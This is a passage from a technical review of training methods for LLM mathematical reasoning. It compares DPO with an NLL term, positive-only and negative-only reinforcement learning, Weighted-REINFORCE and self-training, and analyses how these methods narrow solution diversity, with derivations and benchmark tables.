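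The accuracies cover GSM8K and two further tests, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Chosen answers only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO, after training on chosen answers | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an NLL term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
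| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

Training only on the chosen answers is the same as one round of STaR without its hints. It raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten points, although it barely separated the chosen samples from the rejected ones. Accuracy can therefore improve even when the margin between sampled solutions is small. DPO alone did worse on GSM8K than training only on the chosen answers, even though its margin kept growing. It lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, and lowered it further when it started from a model already fine-tuned on them.

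The benefit of adding wrong answers varied by benchmark. In the first round, the combined loss beat positive-only training by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.9 on MATH. Pang and colleagues hypothesise that positive-only training falls behind because it also makes the rejected solutions more likely. Their curves are consistent with this, but they did not vary the likelihood of rejected solutions separately from the rest of the training.

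The gap between 65.2% for positive-only training and 81.6% for preference optimisation exaggerates what the wrong answers contributed, because Pang and colleagues ran only preference optimisation for several rounds. In each round, they sampled new solutions from the latest model, which also became the new reference model. A second round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the data in the first round raised it only to 74.8%, so fresh samples helped more than extra samples from the old model. Doubling the data for positive-only training gave 66.9%.

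As the model improved, it also produced fewer wrong answers to pair with correct ones. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to try to get enough errors, but accuracy rose by only half a point in the fourth round. When the model answered each question 32 times and gave its most common answer, accuracy rose from 70.7% before training to 88.7% after it.

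### How the NLL term changes the balance

The combined loss adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, divided by its length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Pang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The extra term strengthens the push on the chosen response and leaves the push on the rejected one as it was. If $a$ is the strength of the NLL push relative to the DPO push, the step is $C\left[(1+a)\,g^+-g^-\right]$. In the case with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the changes are

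$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C(4a-1),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C(5a-4)$$

The chosen response becomes more likely only if $a$ is above 0.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if $a$ is below 0.8. Both happen when $a$ is between these values. The margin grows by $C(3-a)$, so a stronger NLL term slows its growth. Above $a=3$ the margin shrinks, as it does for this pair under positive-only training.

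Yuan and colleagues derive the same trade-off for any loss of this kind. A heavier weight on the chosen response makes it easier for that response's probability to rise and harder for the rejected one's to fall. Some weight achieves both unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, and Yuan and colleagues show that weighting the gradients in inverse proportion to their lengths is enough. Here the lengths are 2 and 3, so the chosen gradient needs 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one, or $a=0.5$. The range of suitable weights narrows as the two directions get closer.

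A fixed $\alpha$ does not keep $a$ fixed, because the DPO push fades as the margin grows and the NLL push does not. For a chosen response of 100 tokens, with the settings of Pang and colleagues and the gradients of this example held constant, the balance shifts as follows:

| Reference-relative margin (nats) | Relative weight $a$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.2C | −3.0C | +2.8C |
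| 10 | 0.37 | +0.5C | −2.1C | +2.6C |
| 30 | 2.1 | +7.4C | +6.5C | +0.9C |

$C$ shrinks by a factor of about ten from the first row to the last. In this example, the term is slightly too weak at first and later so strong that both responses become more likely. Real gradients change during training, and in the GSM8K runs the chosen solutions became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely.

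The NLL term has to be in the loss during DPO. Supervised training on the chosen responses beforehand did not replace it, and DPO after such training reached 60.3%. With the term in the loss, the result was 73.1% with or without the earlier supervised stage. Pang and colleagues caution that almost all their responses came from the model itself and so had fairly high probabilities to begin with. They leave open whether the term is necessary for pairs from other sources.

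### Whether the softmax already lowers wrong answers

A serious objection to the third premise is that the softmax makes all probabilities add up to one, so other answers must lose whatever probability the correct ones gain. Training only on correct answers would then provide implicit negatives, and explicit ones might be unnecessary.

Xu and Fang (2026) built Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO) on this idea in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. They also doubt that explicit negatives can do much, because there are so many ways to get a problem wrong that a few sampled errors cover hardly any of them. But the errors sampled from a model are mostly the ones it is most likely to make, rather than a random selection of all possible errors.

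Xu and Fang prove that a positive-only step lowers the logit of every wrong response in proportion to the response's probability, apart from a correction for an additional term in their loss. The proof assumes that each whole response has its own logit, which removes the first two premises because responses then share no words or parameters. Under this assumption, the margin between a correct and a wrong response always widens. In a real network the inner product can be large and positive, a case the theorem does not cover.

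The implicit downward push on any particular long solution is also extremely small. A wrong solution with a log-probability of −100 nats has a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$, and its logit falls in proportion to that probability. Overlap in wording with a correct solution can easily outweigh this decrease.

A lower logit does not guarantee a lower probability either. Suppose a problem has only three possible answers, each with its own logit, and a step pushes up the correct one:

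| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.37 |
| Common error | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.55 |
| Rare error | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

The rare error becomes more probable even though its logit has fallen, because the common error's logit has fallen much further. Xu and Fang therefore overstate the effect when they write that the supervised part of their loss "already decreases the probability of every incorrect response". Still, the implicit negative has lowered the probability of the common error, where a reduction is most needed.

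### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

A better version of the objection allows responses to share parameters. Take one problem, and suppose the model answers it correctly with probability $P$. Write $\bar g_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ for the average gradients of the log-probabilities of its correct and wrong answers, when the answers are fresh samples at temperature 1. The total probability is always one, so the average gradient over all samples must be zero:

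$$P\,\bar g_{\text{correct}}+(1-P)\,\bar g_{\text{wrong}}=0$$

The two averages therefore point in opposite directions. A small step along $\bar g_{\text{correct}}$ raises the average log-probability of the correct samples and lowers that of the wrong ones by $P/(1-P)$ times as much. With $P$ at 0.6, an average gain of 1 nat for the correct samples comes with an average loss of 1.5 nats for the wrong ones. Some wrong answers may still become more likely, especially those that closely resemble a correct one.

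This seems to contradict the curves of Pang and colleagues, in which the rejected solutions became more likely. Their training differed from the idealised case in several ways. They sampled at temperature 0.8, which favours tokens the model already considers likely. Training on such samples makes the model more confident in its usual way of writing, which makes both correct and wrong solutions more likely. They had at most 30 samples per problem and trained on them for up to 5,000 steps, while the model moved away from the version that generated them. Each step also included other problems, whose gradients can make both kinds of solution more likely. No experiment has separated these causes.

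The argument from shared text thus applies best to training that reuses a fixed set of samples, as STaR and rejection fine-tuning do, and is weaker for reinforcement learning that draws new samples at every step. Subtracting the average reward in reinforcement learning gives wrong answers a negative weight, but this mainly makes the update less noisy and does not change its direction when averaged over all possible samples. Reducing the noise can matter a great deal with few samples per problem, but training only on correct answers can still work when the samples are fresh.

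### Positive-Only Policy Optimization

POPO belongs to this second kind of training. In each step it samples eight answers per problem at temperature 1, discards the wrong ones and raises the log-probabilities of the rest. Each correct answer has a weight equal to its probability divided by the total probability of the correct answers in the group. POPO also has three stabilising parts:

- A second copy of the model follows the trained one slowly, as a moving average of its parameters.
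- A penalty keeps the trained model's internal representations of correct answers close to those of the slow copy.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers.

For whole solutions, the weights are very uneven. If three correct solutions have log-probabilities of −80, −90 and −100 nats, the first receives more than 99.99% of the weight. Taken literally, the formula trains the model almost entirely on its most probable correct answer to each problem.

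Xu and Fang trained six models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and compared POPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that subtracts the average reward and so also pushes wrong answers down. The figures are pass@8, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.0% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.1% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
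| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.0% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | – | 47.8% | 50.2% |

POPO had the higher average with all six models. Xu and Fang emphasise a result on AIME 2025, a competition set, where POPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.67% and GRPO 30.00%. This is weaker evidence, because the set has only 30 problems and the difference amounts to two of them. With R1-Distill-7B, GRPO was ahead on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and Fang suggest that this model's samples varied less, and that its wrong answers may have been more informative. The conference version, *Improve Reasoning Ability by Reinforcing Only from Positive Rollouts* (2026), describes POPO as matching GRPO and sometimes surpassing it, which fits these results well.

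These results are evidence against the claim that a model can learn to reason well only if its loss lowers the probability of wrong answers. All the scores are pass@8, so they do not show how often a single answer is correct. Accuracies also do not show whether the wrong answers became less probable.

The ablations, in which Xu and Fang removed or changed one part of the method at a time, give some indication of whether implicit negatives are responsible. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and the larger OlympiadBench:

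| Version | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7% | 48.2% |
| GRPO | 16.3% | 50.3% |
| POPO | 23.3% | 51.2% |
| Equal weights for all correct answers | 16.7% | 49.1% |
| No slow copy | 13.3% | 48.4% |
| No penalty on representations | 13.3% | 50.2% |
| Correct and wrong answers both pushed up | 13.3% | 48.1% |
| The same, with equal weights | 6.7% | 39.3% |

Xu and Fang prove that the representation penalty adds nothing to the implicit negative gradient, and their proof doesn't depend on the slow copy. The implicit negatives are therefore just as present when either part is removed. Yet without the slow copy, the OlympiadBench score was almost as low as the untrained model's, so the softmax alone evidently does not account for the improvement.

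The version that also pushed up wrong answers scored slightly below the untrained model on OlympiadBench, and its advantage on AIME 2025 was two problems. Xu and Fang were surprised that it still performed reasonably, and they attribute this to implicit negatives created by the weights. The simpler explanation is that it learned very little. The version with equal weights for correct answers, which is the closest to ordinary positive-only training, gained 0.9 points on OlympiadBench, compared with 2.1 for GRPO.

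### Removing one half of DPO

POPO leaves out wrong answers throughout training. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO can work without its push on the chosen or the rejected response for part of a run. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and computed the chosen and rejected parts of the gradient separately. Every 1,000 steps, they checked whether each part made the finished model's answers more probable.

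At the start, the gradient from the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the gradient from the rejected responses worked against this. The rejected-response gradient began to help at around step 3,500, and from about step 5,500 the chosen-response gradient moved the model away from its final answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was by then overfitting to the chosen responses. The two gradients remained comparable in size, so a change in their relative sizes alone does not explain the reversal.

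In two runs, dropping the half that seemed to work against the final answers lowered the win rate, made training unstable, or both. One run omitted the negative half for the first 3,000 steps, and the other continued from step 6,000 without the positive half. The dropped half had been keeping the other in check. The remaining half was not strengthened to compensate, so part of the decline may come from weaker updates overall. The data were also chat preferences, where a rejected answer is worse but not necessarily wrong.

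Wang and colleagues found that shifting the emphasis gradually from chosen to rejected responses worked better. For Qwen3-1.7B, the schedule they selected used only the chosen responses for the first 100 steps, at double strength, and only the rejected ones from step 200. Other schedules of this type reached win rates of 84% to 88% against the model before DPO, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. In some of the Pythia runs, however, performance dropped markedly late in training, once the push away from rejected responses dominated. Training on chosen responses alone can thus be a useful first stage when rejected responses follow, but the model still needs some push towards the chosen responses late in training to avoid deteriorating.

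## How repeated training on correct answers narrows the range of solutions

Most problems have several correct solutions, which may use different methods or the same method in different words. Repeated training on correct answers tends to concentrate the model's output on a few of them, even while its accuracy improves. In an ideal case, filtering out wrong answers leaves the relative proportions of the correct solutions unchanged, so filtering alone is not enough to cause this narrowing.

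### Filtering with unlimited samples

Let $P$ be the total probability that the model gives to correct answers to a problem. If developers could draw unlimited samples and keep every correct one, the kept answers would follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{P}\ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct},\qquad q(y\mid x)=0\ \text{ if } y \text{ is wrong}$$

The supervised loss is lowest when the model matches $q$ exactly. The probability of every correct solution then grows by the same factor, $1/P$. If the model starts with probability 0.30 on one correct solution, 0.20 on another and the rest on wrong answers, it ends with 0.60 and 0.40, and the odds stay at 3 to 2. A second round would change nothing, because the model would no longer give wrong answers to this problem.

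### Losing solutions by chance

In practice, each training round keeps only a few solutions per problem. Suppose that 10% of a model's correct solutions use a certain method and that developers keep four correct solutions at random. The chance that none of them uses the method is $0.9^4$, or 66%. In that case, a model that fitted those four exactly would never use the method again, and later rounds could not restore it because they train only on solutions the model still writes.

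To follow the loss over several rounds, let $q_i$ be the share of solution $i$ among the correct ones, and measure diversity by $D=1-\sum_i q_i^2$, the chance that two randomly drawn correct solutions differ. If the model refits exactly to $k$ samples, the expected square of each new share is $q_i^2+q_i(1-q_i)/k$. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)D$$

With $k=4$, expected diversity falls to 75% of its original value after one round and to 42% after three. With $k=10$, the most that ReST-EM keeps per problem, 73% remains after three rounds. The same formula describes genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. The expected share of each solution never changes, so drift does not favour better solutions. A solution that starts with a 10% share has a 10% chance of becoming the only one left.

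Real training should lose diversity more slowly than in this idealised calculation. A network does not refit exactly to four samples, and both STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model before each round of training. Problems also share methods, and random variation in sampling mostly averages out for a method that works on thousands of problems, so drift is more likely to remove a solution that is specific to one problem. Removing duplicates, as in rejection fine-tuning, also helps, because a rare solution that turns up once then counts as much as a common one that turns up 40 times.

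### Low temperatures and moving targets

A low sampling temperature narrows the mix of solutions even with unlimited samples. It always favours the leading solution, whereas drift can favour any of them. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/\tau$. At 0.8, the temperature that Pang and colleagues used at first, odds of 2 to 1 become 2.4 to 1. If the model fits its samples exactly and every round samples at 0.8, the odds reach 3.9 to 1 after three rounds.

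Reinforcement learning has a similar bias at any temperature. It takes a small step and then samples again, instead of fitting a fixed set of answers. If every whole solution had its own logit, the average step would change the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=s\,\pi_i(1-P)\ \text{ if } i \text{ is correct},\qquad \Delta z_i=-s\,\pi_i P\ \text{ if } i \text{ is wrong}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ and $s$ the step size. With correct solutions at 0.30 and 0.20, the logits rise by $0.15s$ and $0.10s$, so the odds between them grow. Supervised training on fixed samples begins with a step in the same direction, but its target stays at 3 to 2 and later steps correct the excess. In reinforcement learning the target moves with the model, and nothing corrects it.

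Using a first-order approximation, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *ExPO* that the improvement from training on a correct sample is proportional to the sample's current probability. They call this a distribution-sharpening bias. They ignore how one solution's gradient affects other solutions, which is reasonable for solutions to unrelated problems but doubtful for two solutions that share most of their text.

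Narrowing can also spread from one text to another. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) examines the part of an update that depends on the similarity of hidden states. Through this part, changing a token's score in one context also changes it in another, in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden states. If that product is positive, raising the token's score in one context raises it in the other, and by more than any other token's. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between hidden states from different samples in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no negative values. Because the sampled tokens come from the model itself, rewarding them mostly strengthens its existing preferences. The proof does not cover the part of the update that runs through the lower layers.

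### Pushing single tokens up and down

Zhu and colleagues derive what happens to the logits at a single position. Let $y$ be the sampled token and $v$ any other token. If the answer is correct, the update changes the logits in the proportions

$$\Delta z_y\propto\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v\propto-\pi_y\pi_v$$

Reinforcing a correct sample therefore pushes down every token the model did not sample, including those that would have led to other correct solutions. If the answer is wrong, the update instead pushes the sampled token down and the others up, as in the squeezing effect, except for the common factor $\pi_y$. This factor comes from a simplified loss. The loss Zhu and colleagues trained with divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which cancels the factor in the first update.

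In this example, the next token determines the solution method. Tokens A and B lead to correct solutions, and C and D lead to wrong ones. The table gives the probabilities after a single push of strength 1, without the common factor. Entropy, $-\sum_v\pi_v\log\pi_v$, measures how widely the probability is spread.

| Token | Before | Reinforce A | Reinforce B | Penalise C | Penalise D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
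| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| C (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

Reinforcing the correct token A takes probability from B, which is also correct. Penalising C, the common error, makes both A and B more likely. Penalising D, the rare error, makes C more likely and A and B slightly less likely.

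### Training on only the correct or only the wrong samples

Zhu and colleagues tested each half of the reward separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight samples per problem at temperature 1. One run updated the model only on correct samples and another only on wrong ones. For comparison they ran GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. These are the pass@k results of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set, in per cent:

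| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Both, correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

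Positive-only training raised pass@1 by 11 points, but at $k=256$ it left almost three times as many problems unsolved as the untrained model did. Negative-only training, which never reinforced a correct answer, came within a point of PPO at $k=1$ and matched the untrained model at $k=256$.

Zhu and colleagues write that positive-only training falls below the base model for $k$ above 8, but the value of $k$ at which this happens varies by benchmark. On MATH, the positive-only model was behind at $k=4$. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it fell behind at $k=8$ and ended at 92.5%, compared with 100% for the base model. On AIME 2025, the two models were within a point of each other from $k=8$ to $k=128$ and differed by one problem out of 30 at $k=256$. At $k=1$, positive-only training had the best score of all on both competition sets.

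Entropy on the test problems fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the base model's under negative-only training. PPO and GRPO came in between. Positive-only training also produced the highest share of training problems with all eight samples correct, but its test accuracy levelled off early.

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. This model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with the mode switched off. In thinking mode, the untrained model scores 94.5% on MATH at $k=1$ and 97.8% at $k=64$. With the mode off, negative-only training reached 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training did not improve the model and made its results on MATH and AMC23 significantly worse. The model already had the ability to reach the higher scores, but positive-only training strengthened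 the way of answering that dominated its samples. GRPO's success shows that training can reinforce correct answers and still recover this ability, provided it also uses wrong ones.

The last row of the table comes from their reweighted objective, Weighted-REINFORCE:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{positive}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{negative}},\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

It keeps the full penalty on wrong samples and reduces the reward for correct ones to a tenth. On AIME 2025 it had the best or joint best score at every $k$ above 1, and solved 17 of the 30 problems at $k=256$, compared with 14 for the base model. It also avoided the noticeable decline in performance that negative-only training showed after hundreds of steps.

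### Why the two halves behave differently

The difference between the two halves is harder to explain than it appears from the token-level gradients, because on average both halves make the same update. In the four-token example, the model samples A 30% of the time and B 20%. The two reinforcing pushes, weighted by these frequencies, change the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.15, +0.10, −0.225 and −0.025. The two penalising pushes, weighted by 45% and 5%, change them by the same amounts. Positive-only and negative-only reinforcement learning would be the same algorithm with unlimited samples and equal step sizes, because the gradients of fresh samples average to zero.

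Choosing the weight on correct samples therefore amounts to choosing a baseline. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) studies an algorithm that weights each sample by $r-V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 gives positive-only training and a baseline of 1 gives negative-only training. Weighted-REINFORCE with $\lambda=0.1$ is equivalent to a baseline of 0.91, apart from the step size. The paper studies off-policy samples, for which positive-only and negative-only training give different updates on average.

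The contrast in the experiments must therefore come from having few samples and reusing them. On a problem that the model always solves, the average positive update is zero, but any particular eight samples still push the model towards whatever they happen to contain. This is the same kind of drift as in repeated self-training. Negative-only training makes no update on such a problem, and neither does GRPO, because subtracting the average reward leaves every sample with a weight of zero. As the model fully solves more problems, these random pushes make up a growing part of positive-only training.

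Negative-only training also pushes the model randomly on problems it always gets wrong, but these pushes narrow the model less. If four tokens are equally likely, raising one token's probability to 1 leaves only that token, while lowering it to 0 leaves the other three. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates on each batch, so the samples were fully on-policy only for the first update.

The loss also averages over the tokens of each response, so the two objectives differ slightly. Positive-only training then gains more from short correct answers, while negative-only training can lower its loss by making wrong answers longer.

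### Lost solutions and lower odds

A model may still be able to solve a problem after its pass@k falls. Suppose training cuts the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 0.1% per sample. Pass@256 on that problem falls from 92% to 23%, but 2,560 samples would bring the chance of solving it back to 92%. In the MATH results, the positive-only model's score was still rising when sampling stopped, with a gain of 0.8 points between $k=128$ and $k=256$. If every further doubling added as much, the model would need about 33,000 samples per problem to match the base model's score at 256, which is more than most users would pay for.

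The sampling settings can prevent a model from ever producing an unlikely solution. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, and there are two possible next tokens, it never picks one whose original probability is below about 15%. A model with lower entropy has more correct continuations below this threshold, and increasing $k$ cannot recover them. Zhu and colleagues do not report a test at temperature 1 without the cut-off, which would show how much of the loss is due to the settings.

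In related work, Dang, Baek and colleagues averaged the parameters of early and late versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. This restored diversity and improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The result suggests that the narrowing is reversible, although the early version may have supplied the missing solutions.

Pass@k is also an indirect measure of the range of solutions. A model could lose four of its five methods for a problem without changing its score, and pass@k can also fall on problems for which the model had only one method. Zhu and colleagues measured entropy and pass@k but not the number of distinct correct solutions, so their experiment supports the claim that output becomes less varied more directly than the claim that the model produces fewer solutions.

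### Other models and later experiments

Zhu and colleagues list their focus on Qwen models as a limitation, since these models have strong mathematical abilities before reinforcement learning. Negative training depends on such abilities because it moves probability from penalised answers to those that already had a reasonable probability under the model. The abstract of their final paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and still describes negative-only training as a consistent improvement. According to a third-party summary of that paper, however, every method made Llama worse, and negative-only training did the least damage. The Llama result therefore only weakly supports the claim that negative-only training improves models in general.

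Differences in pretraining matter for reinforcement learning more broadly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained with little data or unreliable rewards. Further pretraining on mathematical text made Llama behave more like Qwen, so the difference between them seems to come from the training data rather than the architecture. The comparison does not separate correct from wrong samples.

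Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment of training on correct and wrong samples separately, using three models that were all from the Qwen family or built on it. They used a different set of mathematics problems, trained for 300 steps and compared the results with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both kinds of sample. Entropy again fell quickly when the models trained only on correct samples and stayed higher when they trained only on wrong ones. The answers became shorter in the first case and longer in the second.

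The gains from negative-only training did not carry over as well:

| Model | Correct samples only | Wrong samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rose, but less than with both | Reward rose, but less than with both; pass@32 similar to DAPO |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuated, and the output ended in garbled characters |

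Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, kept its pass@32 under negative-only training. Tang and colleagues conclude that both positive and negative samples are necessary. They trained for longer, which may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhu and colleagues saw a decline after hundreds of steps. Tang and colleagues also split each batch into 16 updates instead of four, so more of their updates used outdated samples.

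The reweighted objective performed better than negative-only training. Averaged over five benchmarks, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point on each of the three models. The best weighting of correct and wrong samples is less certain. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training worked best with correct samples at half the weight of wrong ones, rather than a tenth. Settings with the same ratio trained similarly, whatever the absolute weights.

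A test on programming found the same trade-off between small and large $k$. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B on problems from CodeContests, using only the public unit tests as the reward:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
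| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |

GRPO was far ahead at $k=1$ but fell below the untrained model at $k=512$. Weighted-REINFORCE gained 12.5 points over the untrained model at $k=512$, so it did much more than preserve diversity. But it lost accuracy at $k=1$, which had not happened in mathematics. The rewards were also unreliable, because about a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests before training were wrong. GRPO therefore reinforced some errors, and this alone gave an advantage to a method that puts less weight on passing programs. Xu and colleagues did no training run on correct samples only.

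*Aletheia* (2026) tests positive-only training on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that judge whether code is correct. At every size, a version of GRPO that was only partly on-policy but used wrong samples beat RAFT, a fully on-policy method that trains only on correct samples. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues on the value of wrong samples but fits less well with the good results of Positive-Only Policy Optimization. The comparison measures how well the models perform, not how varied their answers are. None of these 2026 experiments repeats the full pass@k comparison between correct-only and wrong-only training.

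### Why penalising wrong answers need not squeeze the distribution

The squeezing effect concentrates probability on the most likely token when training penalises another one, which seems to be the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. But the effect on entropy depends on which token is penalised. In the four-token example, penalising D, an unlikely token, lowers the entropy from 1.19 to 1.07 nats, while penalising C, the most likely token, raises it to 1.22. The model samples C nine times as often as D, so on-policy training mostly penalises likely tokens.

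Tang and colleagues tested this directly by changing the weight of the most probable 20% or least probable 20% of tokens in correct or wrong samples. The results matched all four columns of the table. Entropy fell when they put more weight on likely tokens in correct answers or unlikely tokens in wrong ones. It rose when they put more weight on unlikely tokens in correct answers or likely tokens in wrong ones.

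On-policy sampling protects against squeezing only while the samples are fresh. After several updates against the same wrong answer, further updates begin to resemble those on D because the answer's tokens are no longer likely. Zhu and colleagues limited this with clipping, which stops updates from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen by 20% since sampling.

Training can also spread probability too widely, as the garbled output of Qwen3-8B-Base suggests. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to training that repeatedly takes probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones become likely enough to appear. High entropy can therefore occur without a wide range of correct solutions. Tang and colleagues also counted the short word sequences in a model's answers that had never appeared before in training. Negative-only training produced the most, but garbled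 text would also score highly on this measure.

Penalising incorrect answers can also lower the probability of correct answers that share text with them, as in DPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that the likelihood of correct responses sometimes rose only slightly, or fell, during GRPO training. So although on-policy sampling makes penalties less likely to concentrate the distribution, it does not ensure that the probability taken from incorrect answers goes to correct ones.

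## What happens when problems or correct solutions are few

Positive-only self-training can learn only from problems that the model already solves at least some of the time. It can therefore run short of material in three ways, and "overfitting" means something different in each:

| What is scarce | What overfitting means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The model learns habits that work only on the training problems | Accuracy on training problems and on new ones, after every round |
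| Distinct correct solutions to each problem | The model learns the wording and the flaws of the few solutions it sees | Test error with more and more solutions to the same problems |
| Hard problems with any correct solution | The model mostly practises what it can already do | Share of training problems with at least one correct sample, and test accuracy by difficulty |

One shortage can occur without the others. For example, the largest model in the rejection fine-tuning experiments had plenty of problems and correct solutions, but hardly any of those solutions were distinct. On MATH, Singh and colleagues' model solved only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so a third contributed nothing.

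### Few problems

The results of ReST-EM (2023) suggest that repeated training on a small set of problems soon stops helping. Singh and colleagues trained on the 7,500 MATH problems and, separately, on 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. On MATH, their larger model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41% after the second round, and the third added only about one point. On APPS, PaLM 2-L gained 6.4 points and a smaller model gained 5.6, but most of the improvement came in the first round. After that, accuracy fell on APPS and on the 164 problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex.

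Meanwhile, accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly with each round. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to a small set of problems, and that APPS suffered more because it has about a third as many as MATH. The growing gap between training and test accuracy is good evidence of overfitting. The role of dataset size is less certain, because APPS also differs from MATH in subject and in how a program checks the answers. A single round on only 1,000 MATH problems gave a significant gain. In that experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attribute to variation between training runs. They could not afford to repeat the runs, so a difference of one point between rounds may be noise.

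Fading gains are not peculiar to positive-only training, since those of Pang and colleagues also faded although they used wrong answers in every round.

### More solutions to the same problems

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) varied the number of problems and the number of solutions separately. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on them. Test error fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of these examples. At those rates, doubling the data lowers the error by a relative 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

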